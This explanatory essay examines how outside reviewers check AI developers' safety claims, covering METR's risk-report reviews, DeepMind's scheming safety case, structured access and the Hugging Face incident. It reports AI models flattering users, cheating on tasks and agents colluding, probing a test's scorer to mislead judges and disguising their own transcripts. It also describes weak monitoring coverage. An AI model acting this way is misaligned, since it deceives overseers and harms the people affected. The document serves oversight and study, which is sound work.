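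Poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November nearly the same behavior it had rejected in September. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original news report didn't identify them. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

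The decision still shows that people inside OpenAI could stop a launch because of a bad result that only they had seen. Because acting on that result hurt OpenAI's own interests, the decision deserves more weight than a reassurance would.

In other cases of this kind, the developer gave up less. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the release of the original Astra. Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release until it had stronger filters ready. Both companies gave up some sales, but they also let the public know that their models were very good at hacking. Misreporting its own work would not attract buyers to GPT-6.1, so withholding that model is better evidence of candour.

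### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

OpenAI had made the opposite choice seventeen months earlier. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them even when they were angry, mistaken or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

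OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update had passed its standard tests and that people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results from the tests and the trial. It relied on those results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

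The numbers were a poor guide to this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees with them. The trial also measured whether people liked the model, so the flattery probably helped it pass. OpenAI was checking the model with the same kind of signal that had helped cause the flattery, and users' approval was also good for its business.

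OpenAI promised afterwards to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 fits that promise but doesn't really test it, because the model had failed measured evaluations. A harder test would be a model with excellent scores that a few experienced testers distrusted.

### The filters that never ran

A setting intended for internal use kept Anthropic's bioweapon filters switched off on the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with these filters, until April 2026. The lapse did not involve a disputed judgement, because nobody had seen any evidence to disagree about.

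According to The Next Web, the same setting switched off the logging. If a contractor had asked for help with a weapon, the system would have neither blocked the request nor recorded a warning. Anyone who looked for warnings would have found none whether or not contractors were misusing the models, so the absence of warnings had a likelihood ratio of 1.

Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while this was going on, and later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A team told to attack the February argument could have checked every sentence and missed the problem, since none mentioned those platforms. Anthropic has since corrected its February rating for this kind of weapon from "very low" to "low".

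To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

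That is probably right, but the search was least thorough where a careful attacker would have been. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired someone planning an attack, and that a red-teaming job would have given that person what they needed. Their requests would have looked like everyone else's in that job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, there could still be about 30 concerning ones among the 348 that nobody read, even though the search found none in the 30. An outside reviewer might have asked Anthropic to read the rest, which would have taken a few people a few days.

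### How the failures came to light

The GPT-4o update drew wide attention because millions of people used it. Anthropic learned about the contractors' key from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic was also slow to notice that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Rep. Casar of Texas points out in a letter to the company, published by his office, that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By Zvi's count, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs.

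The security blogger's commentary offers a partial explanation. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in a type of traffic where its main monitor checked one request in 500. In another case, AI agents were running unmonitored on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the deletion was an accident, but it has no monitoring records to confirm this.

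Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its monitoring to most internal agentic use of its advanced models. That should help with incidents of the same kind. But it also wrote that the filter failure made it think there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### What the disclosed cases can show

Outsiders can't calculate a success rate from these cases because they don't know how many warnings there were. Suppose a developer gets 100 warnings, acts properly on 60 and wrongly dismisses 40. If it announces 30 of its good decisions and 5 of the bad ones come out, outsiders will see it getting 86% right. A developer can also look worse than it is. One that acts properly on 90 of 100 warnings may treat most of them as routine and announce only 5. If 5 of its 10 mistakes come out, it will seem to be right half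 the time.

Zvi raised his opinion of Anthropic somewhat after reading the August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That reading is reasonable because the company disclosed a good deal that it could have kept quiet, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that it is hiding something worse.

Developers sometimes act on bad news about their own models, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1. But their internal checks aren't enough by themselves, since a basic safeguard at Anthropic was off for eleven months. In these cases, the checks worked best when the company already had a test for the problem, as OpenAI did for models that exceed their permissions. They worked poorly when no test existed or nobody thought to look.

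Counting the warnings that a developer dismissed and never mentioned would take someone from outside with access to the company's records.

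## Outsiders reading the developer's own records

In the lightest form of outside scrutiny, a reviewer reads the developer's argument, usually including the passages the developer cut from the public version, and some of the private evidence behind it. The reviewer can ask questions but doesn't repeat any of the tests. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025.

### How METR grades an argument

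METR's grading method dates from its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR breaks the developer's report into its main claims and rates each one in three ways. Adequacy of information is whether the developer has presented its evidence clearly, or has left an obvious doubt that a little more information would settle. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the developer's level of confidence in it. Agreement is whether METR itself believes the claim, given evidence from other sources as well.

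METR also lists its objections and grades each by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue raises real doubt about one of the claims, but METR thinks the key conclusion still holds. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the 2025 pilot report or in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that followed it.

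### The pilot report of 2025

METR began its official review of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft of the internal stress-testing team's critique, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy.

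METR also listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. They included that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests.

Anthropic initially said that its training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on the model being unable to keep its plans out of that reasoning. The initial answer may well have been an honest mistake, but METR could not have found it by reading the draft more carefully, because the people who wrote the draft believed it too.

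METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account didn't differ much from the company's. The method is promising, but outsiders can't conclude much from one interview.

The main dispute was about how hard it is for a model to hide a goal. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a goal might not be a complex task. Training could teach a model never to write down certain thoughts, much as a person learns not to say some things aloud, and it would then need no plan to conceal them. It might also learn to recognise a test without writing that it had. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far its tests could rule this out.

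METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of a later model. The difficulty depends on the company's own precautions, and without any, even a fairly weak model might succeed.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so the published version omitted more than 11 of the original 23. The review process improved Anthropic's report, but the published review made the company's first draft look stronger than it had been.

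### Opus 4.6 in March 2026

For the next sabotage report, METR avoided this problem by publishing two reviews. One covers the draft it received on 11 February 2026, and the other covers the version Anthropic revised after hearing METR's objections. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February draft because it shows what the company wrote before anyone outside criticised it.

The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was METR's objection that Anthropic looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, although such goals could also arise at other stages of training.

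Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and a draft of the internal critique, and it answered more than two dozen questions. The ratings below come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current training is fairly unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
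| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Limits on its abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| Overall, the risk from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

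METR agreed that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether the company would have found such goals if they existed. The value of the finding depends on how likely the assessment was to detect them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of harmless models would pass the assessment. If only 5% of models with dangerous goals would also pass, a pass reduces the odds of danger to about 5% of what they were before. If 60% would pass, it reduces the odds only to about 63%.

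One of METR's two reasons for doubt was evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. METR expected that models could tell many of Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, and thought the company hadn't investigated how much this affected the results.

The other was that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. While measuring what the model could do, METR found 19 attempts in which it had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of measurements used different infrastructure and different checks for cheating. METR argued that if the assessment had missed these faults, it might have missed worse ones. But METR didn't think that a model that cheats on programming tasks must be plotting something.

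Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. In private answers to METR, the company said that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check and found that these looked no worse than the rest. After learning this and other details, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

METR also admitted that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its coding tool, up from 10% at the time. That advice looks sound in hindsight, because the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in August came from traffic that its main monitor rarely checked.

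### A lighter review in October 2026

By August, Anthropic's argument about misaligned models had grown to eight main claims, several with sub-claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

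METR therefore had less supporting evidence for this review than for the pilot a year earlier, although the models had become far more capable. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators much fuller access, and they expected later reviews to have different terms. Anthropic could redact or veto their text but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

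By then, Anthropic had moved closer to one of METR's earlier objections. It listed the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than it believed among the limitations of its argument. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company said this could weaken its behavioural tests as evidence. Anthropic may have reached this view without METR's help, and admitting the weakness doesn't improve the tests. But readers of the August report could at least learn about the problem from the developer itself.

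### Right answer, weak argument

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk while criticising how the company reached its conclusion. It did so in the pilot, in its March review of Opus 4.6 and in its May review of the staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

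The simplest explanation is that the earlier models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous, so even a weak argument led to the right answer. In that case, METR's agreement is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would judge a model close to that level of danger.

METR's agreement is still more informative than a second reading of the same documents would be, because METR also drew on its own tests and the models' record in public use.

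METR's grading scale also contributes to the pattern, because it rates each flaw by its effect on the key conclusion. If METR has separate reasons to believe that a model is safe, a hole in the developer's argument won't count as critical. Suppose a developer decided that a model was harmless by tossing a coin, and METR already knew from its own tests that the model was harmless. METR could agree with the conclusion and rate the coin toss as a significant issue rather than a critical one. METR's agreement therefore helps readers judge whether the model is dangerous, but the ratings for rigour are more useful for judging whether the developer can be trusted to interpret its own evidence.

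### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one claiming that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

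In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method from work on other safety-critical systems. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had very little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

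Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that nobody's opinion would sway the rest. The team then worked out what the case was supposed to cover and brainstormed ways that a model inside Google could cause severe harm. Two members checked the logic step by step, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. They recorded each reason for doubt, called a defeater. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case might not justify using the model. Throughout, they tried to show that the system wasn't safe, to counteract the natural tendency of people who write a safety case to look for support for it.

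Many of the gaps the reviewers found were in basic definitions. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but didn't specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or had written it only as research.

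DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and described its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found only a short comparison between AI models and human employees, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

They offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases one bad change got past the ordinary controls and caused the damage without anyone needing to be stealthy.

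CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers set as their threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could presumably make the same kind of change and pass it off as a mistake, so the CrowdStrike case weakens the claim that only an exceptionally stealthy model could do great damage.

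The reviewers used likelihood-ratio reasoning to weigh the test results, but published no numbers because they thought these would be too subjective. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could).

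The reviewers held DeepMind to the standard for deciding whether to use a model, which may be too strict if the safety case was only research. They acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised DeepMind for making its argument so clear. They did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues mainly judged whether DeepMind had supported its conclusion, whereas METR, which had private evidence and experience testing Anthropic's models, could say whether it believed Anthropic's conclusion.

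Their advice is mostly about what to settle before arguing over the evidence. Reviewers should find out which decision a safety case supports, exactly which system it covers, how long it stays valid and what counts as harm. They should also decide for themselves which parts look weakest before reading the developer's opinion. If some evidence has to stay confidential, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

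Closer contact with DeepMind might have saved the team a lot of time. They could then have sent the case back early with a list of missing documents, but instead they had to reconstruct much of that material. The review took about four person-months and covered only one round of criticism, and developers in a hurry to launch will want a faster process.

### The Hugging Face transcripts

Reviewers can also read the records of past incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

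OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the records on its premises. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they had planned to spend two days there at the end of July. They left with questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and returned for two days in early August. After they pointed out that the data were still incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for two more days in mid-August and provided a fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

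The extra time let the investigators correct at least one mistake. They had kept seeing "PHASEONE" and took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their last visit they learned that it was a name, usually for a single agent that had organised much of the others' work. If they had stopped after the two planned days, they might have published a wrong account of how the agents coordinated.

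Even in six days, three people couldn't read all of the more than one thousand extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited what they could investigate, excluding earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat.

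Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, under the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would check how they had got their results.

OpenAI described the motive more loosely. According to Kumari, the company reported that its models had become focused on solving the evaluation and had tried to get information related to it. That description fits what the investigators found, but it also fits a simple attempt to steal the answers. A developer can stop such theft by protecting the answers better. Agents that study the scorer are more worrying, because they are trying to learn how to mislead whoever judges them, and the same approach could help them deceive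 the people monitoring their everyday work.

Readers of the published report have limited ways to check this interpretation. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

They also acknowledged, unusually, that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote that this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. Readers therefore know that the pressure favored a milder report, but not how much effect it had. It seems more likely to have softened the tone and emphasis than to have changed the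 findings.

One of the investigators used stronger language in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. The joint report said that OpenAI's invitation set an excellent precedent. Both may be true, but someone who read only the joint report could easily come away less alarmed.

### What a fuller inquiry would cover

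METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the first visit to OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). As The Decoder describes the proposal, an inquiry should first establish what happened: which models were involved, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded with one another. It should also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

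Investigators should then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledged that all of this could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face investigation was close to that narrower version. It described in detail what the agents did and how they reasoned, but OpenAI had excluded the earlier training incidents and the planned fixes, which are central to finding the cause. Outsiders learned a good deal about the agents' motives but much less about why OpenAI's training had produced such agents.

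In July, Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four serious incidents and no others.

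METR helped find the fourth incident without reading any of the records of it. Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of records for METR, and in doing so it noticed that its own set had been incomplete. In the 2025 pilot, a question from METR similarly led the company to re-examine its answer about training. The prospect of an outside reader can make a developer check its work, though this probably depends on the reader being free to ask for more than the developer first offers.

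METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's incidents by late November 2026. Its list of posts from that time includes no such report, but the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so the report's absence from it is weak evidence.

### What a reader of records can miss

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model. In March, METR wrote that there might be misbehaviour nobody had detected yet. Anthropic already had a record of the model getting into a real organisation's systems, but nobody at the company had noticed it, so Anthropic couldn't have told METR about it. (Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the incident may be poor evidence of bad intentions.) METR's suspicion was reasonable, but METR could not have confirmed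 it from the documents it had.

Outside reviewers also have to take many measurements on trust. In the pilot, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic had tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and METR learned about problems with this experiment only because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic said the model's real performance was probably lower than it had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

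The models may tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions. Agents had disguised some of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The investigators saw only small disguises, but they could not count any they failed to recognise. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as other critical security systems.

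In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the interested reader gave reassurances about 952, of which 160 were dangerous, so a model with a reassurance had a 17% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the developer's files contain good evidence of danger for 100 of those 160, while for the other 60 the tests were too weak or nobody ran the right one. An outside reader who spots 80 of the 100, and never objects to a safe model, would lower the chance of danger after a reassurance to 9%. A perfect reader could lower it only to 7%, because finding any of the other 60 requires running the models again.

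## Repeating the tests: structured access and outside researchers

Outsiders who can run a model, and not just read about it, can find errors that are missing from the developer's records. In the hypothetical hacking example, they could discover that the scoring software was faulty or that the model can break into more than 19 networks.

An outside researcher needs the developer's permission to repeat tests on most frontier models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download.

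### What a repeat test needs

An outside researcher repeating a test first needs the same version of the model that the developer tested. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that developers have a commercial reason to swap versions, because the version that does best on a safety test may not be the most useful one to sell. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would identify it without revealing how it works.

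Outside researchers can find it hard to test the same version as the developer, even if the developer is honest. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is a sensible safeguard, but an outsider who ran the 50 practice networks on the public version would mostly be measuring the older model.

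An outside researcher also needs the developer's settings and tools, and the freedom to change them, because a replication that follows the developer's method too closely will repeat its mistakes. In the code speed-up test of Opus 4.6, an outsider who used only Anthropic's standard scaffold would have missed that the model did more than twice as well with an experimental one.

Testing also takes time. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or re-run failed ones. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research and the British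 government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Finally, the outsider needs permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers should give less weight to favorable findings if the developer can block unfavorable ones.

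### Three levels of access

Structured access lets outsiders use a model under controlled conditions without getting a copy of it. Toby Shevlane proposed it in 2022 as an alternative to publishing a model for anyone to download or keeping it private. Outsiders usually send requests through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more access, because a tester who can only ask questions and read the answers will miss too much.

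Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

At Access Level 1, or "black-box" access, the tester can query the model and read its answers and written reasoning, but can't look inside it. The developer also provides versions from different stages of training and a helpful-only version, and lets her switch off the safety filters. This lets her check whether the model can do what it refuses to do. But she will miss any ability her prompts don't draw out. She will probably also miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, because she would have to guess the trigger.

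At Access Level 2, or "grey-box" access, she can also train the model on her own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. If she asks the question 100 times, she has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but if she can see the probabilities, she could find the 0.1% with a single query. Training the model helps reveal abilities it has learned not to show. She may still miss problems that only the model's internal workings would reveal, including some cases of sandbagging.

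Access Level 3, or "white-box" access, lets the tester watch and alter the model's internal activity and inspect the safety filters directly. She also gets the developer's full test reports and the design of its scaffolds, so in the Opus 4.6 case she would have known about the experimental scaffold before she started. She could still misread the model's internal activity, which even developers understand poorly.

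This last level is mostly a proposal. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed model (one that people can't download). They think Level 2 is clearly within reach of frontier developers today. They based these judgements on public information, so some private arrangements may already go further.

### What shallow tests miss

The evidence that testers find more problems with deeper access comes mainly from open models, which researchers can examine and modify without the developer's permission. In 2025, Zora Che and colleagues tested models trained to forget dangerous knowledge and found that 16 steps of further training could undo the forgetting. A black-box tester, who can only ask a model questions, might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares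 black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

Deeper access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Most customers of a closed model can't retrain it freely or alter its internal activity. A test that does so shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a customer could do if the developer sold retraining as a service. For ordinary misuse, a black-box test may be more accurate, if the tester is as persistent as a real attacker. Nobody seems to have measured how much black-box tests understate the danger of closed frontier models, so readers can't add a fixed correction to the results.

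### Keeping the questions secret

Outside testers also need to keep their questions and scoring methods confidential. Bucknall and colleagues note that when an outsider tests a model through an API, the questions pass through the developer's computers. The developer could record them, and they could end up in the training data for its next model. That model might then do well on the test without being any safer. Even without the questions, a developer that knew how the evaluator scored answers could build its models to score well. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that describe how to attack a computer network.

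The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information the other wants to hide. For instance, an evaluator may need to know exactly which version of the model she is testing, while the developer wants to see her requests to make sure she isn't copying it.

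In principle, cryptography or special hardware could let a test run without revealing the evaluator's or the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to use before developers can rely on them at scale. Until then, an evaluator who uses the developer's API has to trust the developer not to use what it sees.

### Researchers without an invitation

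University researchers and independent security specialists can test public models without an invitation, but their tests often look like misuse. A researcher who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions to test its filters may break the terms of service and lose her account. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith. In 2025, Longpre and another group proposed standard reports for flaws and a way to share them with every affected developer, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

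A safe harbour would let critics test a model without needing the developer's approval. However, it requires some way to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. It also applies mainly to models already released, so it would do little to check a decision to launch.

Developers address the first of these difficulties by vetting people through their own programmes. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic planned in September 2026 to expand its Cyber Verification Program, giving verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if the company's safeguards interfere with their biology research.

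These programmes are useful, but the developer decides who gets access. They are also meant mainly to let researchers do their own work, and no one is asked to check whether the developer drew the right conclusion from its own tests.

Anthropic is creating three tiers for the evaluators it invites, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On the lowest tier, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The highest tier is for evaluators working inside the company.

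### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also revealed many cases of cheating. The evidence would be much weaker if, for example, OpenAI had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which METR couldn't find out by testing alone.

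METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI attested to METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's own. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, has said that redactions to one of its public reports removed some details and specific wording of the checklist, so the public can't fully judge these assurances.

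A checklist forces a developer to state things it might otherwise leave out, so staff who know of a problem would have to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. It does less to uncover honest mistakes, and Anthropic's first answer about the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning may well have been one.

### Developers testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

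Another developer has the skill and computing power to do this well. It also gains from finding faults in a competitor's product, which should offset the competitor's wish for good news. In Krishna and Morgan's theory of expert advice, opposing biases of this kind are useful. But each company knew that the other was testing its models too, and both benefit if the public trusts AI companies, so they had reasons to be lenient with each other. The results would also be more useful if the tests were run before release, because these models were already on sale and the findings came too late to affect the launches.

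### Internal models at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went beyond testing public models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of other non-public information. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* describes how it tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic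 judgement.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust. It expected this to change within months. Because METR had broad access, it could reach this conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

The companies couldn't veto the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information. They could also leave the project at any point before approving the release of that information, and METR would not have disclosed that they had left. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether others read METR's private findings about their models and withdrew because the results were bad. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

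### Ten days with Opus 5.5

For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had API access over ten business days, half the time that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR did this work unpaid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

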